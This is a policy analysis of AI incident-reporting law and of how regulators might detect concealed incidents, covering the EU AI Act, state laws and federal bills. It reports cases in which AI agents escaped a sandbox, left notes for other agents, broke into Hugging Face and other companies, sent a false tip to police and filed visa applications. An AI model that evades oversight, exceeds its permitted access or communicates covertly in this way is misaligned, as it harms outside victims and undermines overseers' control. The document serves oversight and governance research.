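Europe's definition also depends on consequences. Fischer and Presta think it arguably does not cover the breach, which caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The last two points are slightly open to dispute. Someone could have claimed a violation of data protection rights if the stolen data had included personal information, and Hugging Face could have described its compromised servers as damaged property. But the company reported only limited losses, so either claim would be hard to support.

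The Code of Practice, by contrast, gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it expressly includes cyberattacks. The Commission has also said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. But Fischer and Presta note that the guidance is not binding, and a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition.

Unreleased models pose a further difficulty, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the two models in the breach was a research prototype. A developer could therefore argue that the Act did not apply to its most capable model, even though that was the model authorities most needed to hear about.

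OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may settle whether the company had a duty to report.

### The breach under the two bills

The FRONTIER Act keeps the four categories from the state laws but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights. As far as is known, the agents did not access the weights of a frontier model. What they did plainly does not fit the catastrophic-risk category, and the deception category raises the same doubts as before.

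The incident probably does count as loss of control. The agents reached a network that OpenAI had meant to keep them off, and OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer might claim that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time. That defence would be weak for the events of July, when OpenAI did not know that it had agents to switch off, but stronger for those of late May, when an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet.

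The AI Incident Reporting Act avoids this problem by covering attempts. A developer would have to report behaviour showing that a model is trying to evade human oversight, circumvent safeguards or "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The break-in clearly qualifies. The agent's use of the package server to reach the internet on 26 May probably does too, whether or not it caused damage.

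OpenAI's best argument against reporting would be the bill's exception for tests. Behaviour is exempt if a test designed to elicit it was the only cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. A hacking test is designed to elicit a kind of unauthorized access, but OpenAI wanted the models to attack the practice targets, not the package server or another company. OpenAI would also have had to show that the behaviour did not indicate what the models would do in deployment, which is difficult after agents have broken into a real business. The note that an agent left on 12 May came from a training run, so the exception may not cover it.

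The bill also covers dangerous capabilities, including the ability to find and chain together software flaws at a scale or speed that could seriously threaten public safety. The agents' use of previously unknown flaws might qualify. If it does, a developer might also have to report a very high score on a hacking test, even if the model had followed every instruction. The remaining categories, which concern chemical, biological and similar weapons and the automation of AI research, do not apply to the breach.

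These duties would not begin immediately. The Commerce Secretary would first have to decide, within 180 days, which models and developers the law covered.

### When the deadline starts

Apart from the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, the fixed deadlines range from two to fifteen days, but what starts the countdown matters more. Under SB 53, it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, it started when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The FRONTIER Act also uses reasonable belief, and the AI Incident Reporting Act gives a developer seven days from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. Under the EU's Code, the countdown starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was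 involved in an incident.

A reporting deadline might have started at any of three points. A team at OpenAI noticed the unusual activity in late May, company leaders dealt with a security incident on 5 July, and staff traced the attack to OpenAI's models on 20 July. The table assumes that the team noticed the activity on 31 May, the latest possible date, and that the relevant rule treated each event as reportable.

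| Deadline | Counting from 31 May | Counting from 5 July | Counting from 20 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours | 3 June | 8 July | 23 July |
| 5 days | 5 June | 10 July | 25 July |
| 7 days | 7 June | 12 July | 27 July |
| 15 days | 15 June | 20 July | 4 August |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the late-May activity was reportable, even California's 15-day deadline would have required a report almost four weeks before the break-in. If only the break-in was reportable, even a 72-hour deadline would have expired twelve days after the attack. The length of the deadline matters only in the middle column, where a report due within 72 hours or five days would have arrived before the attack and one due later would not. OpenAI went public on 21 July, sooner after making the connection than any of these rules would have required.

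Arnold and Llerena would give developers more time in most cases, so that staff can deal with the incident before writing about it. If a full report would interfere with that work, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. The AI Incident Reporting Act similarly requires the Secretary to design rules for cases where the facts are incomplete and to accept supplementary reports.

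A deadline of this kind doesn't help if the developer doesn't notice the behaviour. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A seven-day rule might have saved a few days, but most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. Starting the deadline at the event would be unfair to a developer that had looked carefully and missed something, but starting it at discovery gives developers some reason to look less carefully. Testing duties are meant to address that problem.

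### Facts that are hard to prove

Once lawmakers drop the requirement of harm, they need another way to tell a dangerous event from an ordinary malfunction. Deception and loss of control are natural criteria, but a developer can dispute both because logs of what an agent did seldom establish why it did it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control. It also cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

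Arnold and Llerena argue that deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but that no report should depend on proof of either. They object that existing laws require knowledge that only an investigation could provide, even though the purpose of a report is to start one. A developer that has just found strange traffic on its network cannot know whether the model meant to deceive anyone or whether the risk of mass casualties has risen. Requiring only a reasonable belief reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the developer must still form a reasonable belief about the same facts.

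Arnold and Llerena would instead have developers report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. This is a sensible aim but a loose rule, because a developer could easily claim afterwards that it had expected the behaviour. They recognise the need for detail, and would let an agency refine the list by regulation.

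*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives a definition that is easier to apply. The document covers the training and testing of advanced AI agents, which the Trump administration calls super intelligence. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise either the limits their operator set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. The definition applies whatever the agents' motives, and whether or not anyone outside the company was affected. An investigator mainly has to compare what the agents did with what the operator permitted.

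The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident under this definition, and the agent that reached the internet in May probably caused one too. The note in the package server is less clear. It may not have been significant, but the guidance tells developers to confine communication between agents to intended channels. Hoefer also describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident, but the state laws would almost certainly not cover it, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign of deception.

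The guidance is voluntary, so for now no developer has to report under it. It may still influence what states require. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's.

### Behaviour that a test provokes

Most of these texts make some allowance for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In these tests, developers try to get models to lie or escape so that they can find and fix weaknesses. If developers had to report every time a model misbehaved in such a test, the developer that tested most thoroughly would look the most dangerous, and others might test less.

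The wording of the exception determines how much behaviour developers can leave unreported. In the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, it applies only to the deception category. If an agent escaped a sandbox during a test of its ability to escape, the FRONTIER Act could therefore still count this as a loss of control, which seems too strict if the test took place inside a second, secure sandbox. The three conditions in the AI Incident Reporting Act are more precise, but one of them requires the developer to judge whether the behaviour indicates what the model would do in deployment, and researchers can disagree about that for months.

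The federal guidance needs no separate exception because it covers only uninstructed actions. If an agent is told to attack a practice server and goes on to attack a real one, only the second attack is uninstructed. But this limit leaves gaps. If a hostile outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the action as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident, although the authorities might well want to know about it. A developer that had told its agents to solve a task by any means necessary could also claim to have instructed almost anything they did.

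### Hazards, near misses and harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in the design of a reporting system. One is how far a danger must have developed before someone reports it, which the paper calls the level of risk materialization. Reporting can begin at a hazard (a condition that could lead to harm), a near miss, or actual harm.

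In the OpenAI case, the hazard was a package server that gave agents a way out of the sandbox, and it existed before any agent used it. The closest event to a near miss came on 26 May, when an agent got out but, as far as is known, damaged nothing. Harm occurred on 11 July. A rule that required developers to report only harm could only have helped the authorities respond. A rule that also covered near misses could have warned them and other developers about six weeks earlier. A rule that covered hazards might have produced a report even earlier, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised the weakness. It would also have required every developer to send the government a list of its insecure systems.

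Requiring reports before anyone is hurt also changes the developer's incentives. Reporting carries less legal risk because there is no victim to sue, but the requirement is harder to enforce because there is no victim to alert the authorities. Earlier reporting also gives the authorities more time to delay a launch, which may be the developer's chief worry.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Hoefer explains that a collection of near misses can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, a pattern that a single accident can't show.

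Even texts that include near misses define them differently. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers a near miss only if the harm would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and only if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. If an agent's attack failed because the target was offline, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own firewall stopped the attack, the near-miss clause would not apply, though the clause on attempts might. The federal guidance has no such restriction and counts any event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so a near miss can be two steps away from harm.

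Developers have reason to report even events that safeguards caught, because a firewall that stops an agent today may not stop a more capable one in six months, and other developers would benefit from knowing what the agent tried. There is also a case for excluding these events, since the safeguards worked. However, the bill's test requires the developer to work out why a disaster did not happen, which again takes an investigation.

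Wei and Heim studied nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and considered how voluntary channels can work alongside mandatory thresholds. A mixture could suit AI, with developers required to report the more serious events and invited to report the rest. Credit would be most useful for encouraging the voluntary reports. A new scheme might follow the Justice Department in giving no credit for reports that the law already requires.

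### A long list or a short one

The three state laws would not clearly have required a report on the Hugging Face breach, which shows the problem with a short list of reportable events. If developers had to report only deaths and billion-dollar losses, a government would mostly receive reports of events it would learn of from the news anyway.

A long list could fail less visibly, because serious reports would be hard to find among minor ones. As an invented example, suppose that five developers each run 200,000 agent tasks a week, and that in one task in a thousand an agent tries to get around a restriction. A rule that covered every attempt would generate 1,000 reports a week. If an official needed two hours to read each one properly, the agency would need 50 full-time readers. If only one attempt in 500 revealed a serious weakness, they would be looking for two reports among the 1,000.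 The AI Incident Reporting Act sets no minimum severity for attempts to circumvent safeguards, so the number of reports would depend heavily on the Secretary's guidelines. The bill does tell the Secretary to minimise undue burden.

California will face the same problem if it widens its definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early design decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years. It also says the state should ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

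The amount of detail can vary with the seriousness of the event. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can cover a wide range of events if each report is brief, and they reserve the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They also favour periodic reports, which would let developers combine minor events. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to send the government a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and developers could submit these periodic reports through the same channel.

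The best rule would probably require developers to file a short report promptly whenever an agent gets past a limit they set, with no need to prove harm, deception or increased risk. Attempts that the safeguards stopped could go into the quarterly summary unless they revealed something new. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the agent that reached the internet in May, and Anthropic would have had to report the visa applications. A model that merely cheated on a coding test would appear in a table of similar cases.

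This would still leave developers some control over what they had to report, because they set the limits. A developer that allowed its agents to use the internet freely would have nothing to report when one did so. The federal guidance partly addresses this by counting implicit limits as well as explicit ones. Lawmakers could also set some limits themselves, starting with a ban on unauthorized entry into anyone else's computers. Developers would then have to report any such entry, however much freedom they had given their agents.

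## Could a regulator find dangerous behaviour that a developer hides?

An authority can punish a developer for failing to report an event as required only if it learns of the event some other way. Its chances of doing so depend largely on where the event happened. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outsiders see little of internal deployment (a developer's use of its own models within the company) unless something escapes.

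Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that if OpenAI or Anthropic had stayed silent about their models' break-ins, no independent institution would have discovered them. This is probably right about Anthropic but too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had published an account of the attack and contacted law enforcement before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

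### Victims and their security logs

Victims are the source of evidence that depends least on the developer. Hugging Face did not need permission to examine its own servers, and OpenAI could not make it delete its log of the attack. A developer could try to pay a victim to stay silent through a private settlement, but it would first have to admit its role to the victim.

It is easier to work out from a log what happened than who did it. Hugging Face still hadn't identified the culprit when OpenAI came forward. Investigators might have done so eventually, perhaps by asking which companies were running the hacking test whose answers the agents were looking for, but we can't tell how long that would have taken.

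Many victims don't notice a break-in. According to Freedman and Hadfield, Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins months after they happened, when it reviewed its records following OpenAI's announcement. In one case the models had stolen data, and in another they had planted malware. Two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed. Counting Hugging Face, at most two of the four victims detected the intrusion, and only one made it public before the developer did. Four cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate. They also overstate how often victims detect break-ins, because a break-in that neither the victim nor the developer noticed would not be among them.

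Some recipients see the behaviour without realizing that a model is responsible. Officials get many bad tips and half-finished forms from humans, so the Philadelphia police and the State Department had little reason to suspect that Anthropic's models had sent them some. In other cases, nobody receives anything, as when an OpenAI agent reached the internet in May.

### Tests of released models

Outside researchers can buy access to a released model, run the same test hundreds of times and publish the results for others to check. The developer can close a researcher's account if the model runs only on its own servers, but it can't withdraw weights it has already released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practice.

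Researchers are good at finding what a model will do for any customer, such as giving dangerous instructions or cheating on a task, so a developer would struggle to conceal such behaviour for long after a release. But researchers can't see what happens inside the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

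Government testers can get further, since developers often give them access to models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute said its staff had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. This was getting harder, though. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

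A developer could not easily keep important findings like these from testers once it had handed over the model. But under a voluntary agreement, the developer chooses which models to hand over and when, and it can stop, so a company that wants to hide how an internal prototype behaves can withhold it.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Apollo had an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators, since it was trying to become one at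 the time. But the breach supports its argument, because no test of OpenAI's products would have covered the unreleased prototype.

### What cloud and chip suppliers can see

Suppliers of computing power hold records that a developer doesn't control. These records are most useful for showing that a large model exists. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from the office of Rep. Trahan, a co-sponsor, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that rented 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach that threshold. A cloud company could hardly overlook use on that scale.

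The same records contain little information about how the model behaved. An agent that leaves notes for other agents uses about as much computing power as one that only does its task. Network records are more promising because they can show traffic leaving a system and could help investigators match an attack to a customer. But the supplier would not know which connections the developer had meant to forbid.

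A developer that owns its data centres keeps most of these records itself. The FRONTIER Act does not require suppliers to report, so a regulator would need their cooperation or a court order, and it would usually have to suspect something before it could get either.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal things that no outsider could. In late May, for instance, only people at OpenAI could have told an authority what its agents were doing.

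The chance that someone reports a hidden finding rises quickly with the number of people who know about it. Suppose ten employees know, and each has a 3% chance of telling an authority. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If each has a 1% chance, it falls to about 10%. Real colleagues would not decide independently, since they share managers and talk to each other, but modest changes in how safe they feel could still make a large difference to the chance that one of them reports.

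California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish covered employees who report either a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's rules for frontier developers. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

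Critics think this leaves too many people out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. The law covers employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a package server and sees strange traffic may not qualify. Even a safety researcher would have had to connect the events of May to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California's general whistleblower law covers far more employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and staying silent about those events may have been legal.

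The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department in confidence. It has no provision for what happens if the company finds out who made the report. The responsible official would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public.

The bill might also weaken California's existing protection for employees who report violations. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets. The clause covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting but doesn't mention employees, so SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive. But an employee's right to report violations of SB 53 would be much less useful if most of the law's other rules no longer applied.

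A developer can't completely prevent insiders from revealing a finding, but it can reduce the number who might by limiting who knows about it.

### Audits and levels of assurance

Auditors depend more on the developer because they work largely from records that the company creates and keeps. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they accept less without checking it and examine the whole organization.

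AAL-1 represents the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-level risks. The paper makes it a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

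A regulator worried about concealment would want an AAL-4 audit, which nobody can provide. A lower-level audit could still catch a developer that hid something carelessly or whose staff answered questions honestly. But if the audit found nothing, that would be weak evidence that nothing was hidden.

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can also make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they want periodic reviews combined with automated monitoring, and extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents. They also want audits to cover internal deployment.

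The evaluation group METR came close to this in a pilot exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment window closed on 16 March, eight weeks before an agent left the first note in OpenAI's package server.

According to Ziosi, California trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The state still needs stronger capacity to evaluate models for that power to be of much use.

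### What the FRONTIER Act would compel

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Auditors would check whether the company followed its own published safety framework. They would have a right of access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, though the company could restrict copying and note-taking.

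A yearly audit could expose a hidden incident, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and a competent auditor would ask to see the incident files. But the audit could easily miss an event that the company never wrote down or never classed as an incident.

The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. The organization would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not withhold it. Each report would have to describe any material limits on access.

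If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the organization would have to say so within seven days. It would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

The obvious gap in the bill is investigative power, since none of its nine sections lets the Under Secretary issue a subpoena, inspect a developer's premises or question its staff under oath. The nearest equivalent is a right to see a verification organization's unredacted report and supporting materials, which would not include records the organization never saw. For developers too small to need such an organization, the Under Secretary would have little beyond the annual audit report and their own filings.

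The Attorney General could sue over a violation and then demand documents through the court, but would first need grounds to sue. Subpoenas under existing law have the same limitation, so they work well for establishing the details of a known incident but poorly for discovering an unknown one. Delaware's subpoena to OpenAI and the Senate's investigation both came after the breach was public.

Fines would help enforce the access rights. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for withholding records from a verification organization, and up to another $1 million a day for failing to report a critical safety incident. The worked example of the developer's choice uses the combined figure of $2 million a day.

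Verification organizations might also favour developers, since each developer would choose and pay its own. The bill requires these organizations to be independent of the AI industry, and one could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill shields them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Their main incentive to be honest would therefore be the threat of losing the licence, which depends on an Under Secretary willing to revoke it.

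This would take time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an organization.

### Embedded evaluators

Developers have begun to admit outside evaluators by agreement. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started working this way and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace.

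*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main conditions of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, model architecture details and information covered by lawyer-client privilege. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

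These terms are good on the whole. But companies often put their lawyers in charge of investigating a serious incident, so the privilege category could prevent METR from publishing the most sensitive account of what went wrong.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access in September, but the programme announced in November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the details of each assignment and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

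| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Notable limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in categories set in advance |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers that one run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls in training, tests and internal use | Four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
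| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The restrictions on employees matter most for concealment. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned something like the events of May, Apollo would have a lead but would still need to find the logs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would deter most people with something awkward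 to say. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if Transluce found something alarming in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. The announcement mentions no government recipient.

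Even so, some of these assignments cover places where warning signs can appear. OpenAI's first warning in May came from a training run, and METR will be able to read transcripts and monitoring records from a training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists internal deployment among the four areas that Apollo's team of six will examine. An evaluator with either assignment might have found the agents' notes.

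METR's work at Anthropic offers some evidence that an evaluator's access changes what the public learns. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it treated a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public saw this correction but not most of the evidence behind it. The episode shows that an evaluator can correct a company's emphasis, but since Anthropic gave METR the document, it doesn't show that an evaluator can find what a company hides.

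### Does access by contract count as a threat?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

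Evaluators' funding raises a similar doubt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce, by contrast, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

Gyges is right about authority but probably underestimates how much a developer would hurt itself by revoking access. A developer signs the contract before it knows what the evaluators will find. If Anthropic ended METR's access the week after an incident, METR could tell people, and they would ask why. A company that wanted to hide something would have to keep it from six people who use its internal tools, or send them away and attract suspicion.

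This argument is weaker for a short pilot. OpenAI can decline to renew an assignment that expires after six weeks or four months, which looks much less suspicious than revoking it. A sensitive project can also fall outside the agreed scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on decisions.

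Contractual access therefore creates a threat of detection, but only while it lasts and within its scope. The threat would be much stronger if the law guaranteed the access and required evaluators to report serious findings to an authority, as the FRONTIER Act would do for the largest developers.

| Route | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who can cut it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victims and their logs | Break-ins and other outside harm | Who was responsible; anything without a victim | Nobody, though a victim may agree to keep quiet |
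| Outside researchers | What a released model does for customers | Internal models and company records | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| Government testing | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before release | Models the developer does not offer | The developer, where access is voluntary |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Large training runs; some network traffic | What the model was doing | The developer, if it owns its data centres |
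| Employees | Almost anything they have seen | Whatever few people know | The developer in part, by restricting knowledge |
| Compulsory audits | Incident files and broken procedures | Unrecorded events and careful deception | Lawmakers; the developer can only obstruct |
| Subpoenas | Details of a known incident | Incidents nobody suspects | The courts |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, tests and internal use within their scope | Work outside the scope or after they leave | The developer, by ending or not renewing the contract |

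### How likely is detection?

Nobody has measured the probability of detection for any kind of dangerous model behaviour. The estimates below are judgements based on the cases and access terms described above. Each gives the chance that an authority would learn of the behaviour within about a year and connect it to the developer if the developer said nothing.

| Behaviour | Rough chance of detection |
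| --- | --- |
| Dangerous behaviour that ordinary customers can trigger in a released model | Above 70% |
| A break-in at an organization that notices and investigates | 40% to 70% |
| A break-in or other outside contact that the recipient does not notice or recognize | 5% to 20% |
| An escape to the internet that harms nobody | 5% to 15% |
| A finding from training or internal tests, with no embedded evaluator | Below 10% |
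| The same finding, with an embedded evaluator whose scope covers it | 15% to 40% |

The first estimate is the most reliable, because thousands of people can repeat the discovery. The main uncertainty in the second is attribution, since Hugging Face had excellent evidence and still could not identify who was responsible. The third reflects Anthropic's break-ins, which might never have come out if Anthropic had not searched its old records.

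Whether a regulator learns of the hidden findings depends almost entirely on people inside the company. The estimate without an evaluator assumes that few employees know and that most of them doubt they would have legal protection. The estimate with an evaluator is the least certain in the table, because the programmes at both companies are only weeks old. It also assumes that the evaluator could publish the finding or pass it to an authority, but Transluce could not publish findings about an unreleased model.

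In the worked example, reporting became cheaper than silence once the chance of detection reached 22% to 39%, depending on the case. The chance is probably above that range when a developer's model attacks an alert company, and probably below it when a developer has an alarming test result, unless a well-placed evaluator is on site.

A regulator with two independent sources inside the same company could estimate how many incidents both had missed. Suppose that evaluators found 20 incidents in a year, employees reported 10, and four were on both lists. The evaluators would have caught four of the employees' 10, or 40%, which suggests that the 20 incidents they found were about 40% of a total of 50. The two sources together would have found 26, leaving about 24 that neither had seen. If both sources tended to find the most conspicuous incidents, the true total would be higher than 50 and the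 detection rate lower.

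## Which authorities could offer leniency that a developer would trust?

A developer that expects to be caught still has no reason to confess to an office that can give it nothing in return. Before a cautious lawyer could recommend reporting, the authority on the other side would have to meet four tests:

- It holds a sanction that the developer fears. Otherwise it has nothing to reduce.
- It can commit itself in advance, so that the developer knows what it will get before it files.
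- Its promise holds against other authorities that could punish the same conduct.
- Its staff can judge a technical report. If they can't, a company could win full credit for confessing to the harmless half of an incident.

No authority meets all four tests today. The US Commerce Department could come close if Congress passed the necessary legislation, and the European Commission already has much of what it would need.

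### What each authority can impose

State fines for hiding an AI incident are small. SB 53's penalty section, California Statutes' *California § 22757.15* (2025), allows up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. All three states apply these fines only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't face these fines if they fail to do so.

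The two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the AI Incident Reporting Act up to $2 million. A developer that filed its first report 30 days late would owe at most $1 million in any of the three states, but up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act.

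Since August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. The Hugging Face breach happened a few weeks before Article 101 took effect, so it is uncertain how much of OpenAI's conduct the Commission could fine.

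Three federal agencies have general powers that sometimes apply to AI developers. The Justice Department can seek $500,000 for each felony by a company, or twice the gain or loss the crime caused, but hiding a test result is usually not a crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, polices deceptive claims to consumers. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek about $53,000 per violation if the company later breaks a commission order or rule. These fines can become large, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no authority over dangerous models themselves, but it can penalise a listed company that misleads investors. In the most serious cases, the penalty is roughly $1.2 million per violation or the amount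 the company gained.

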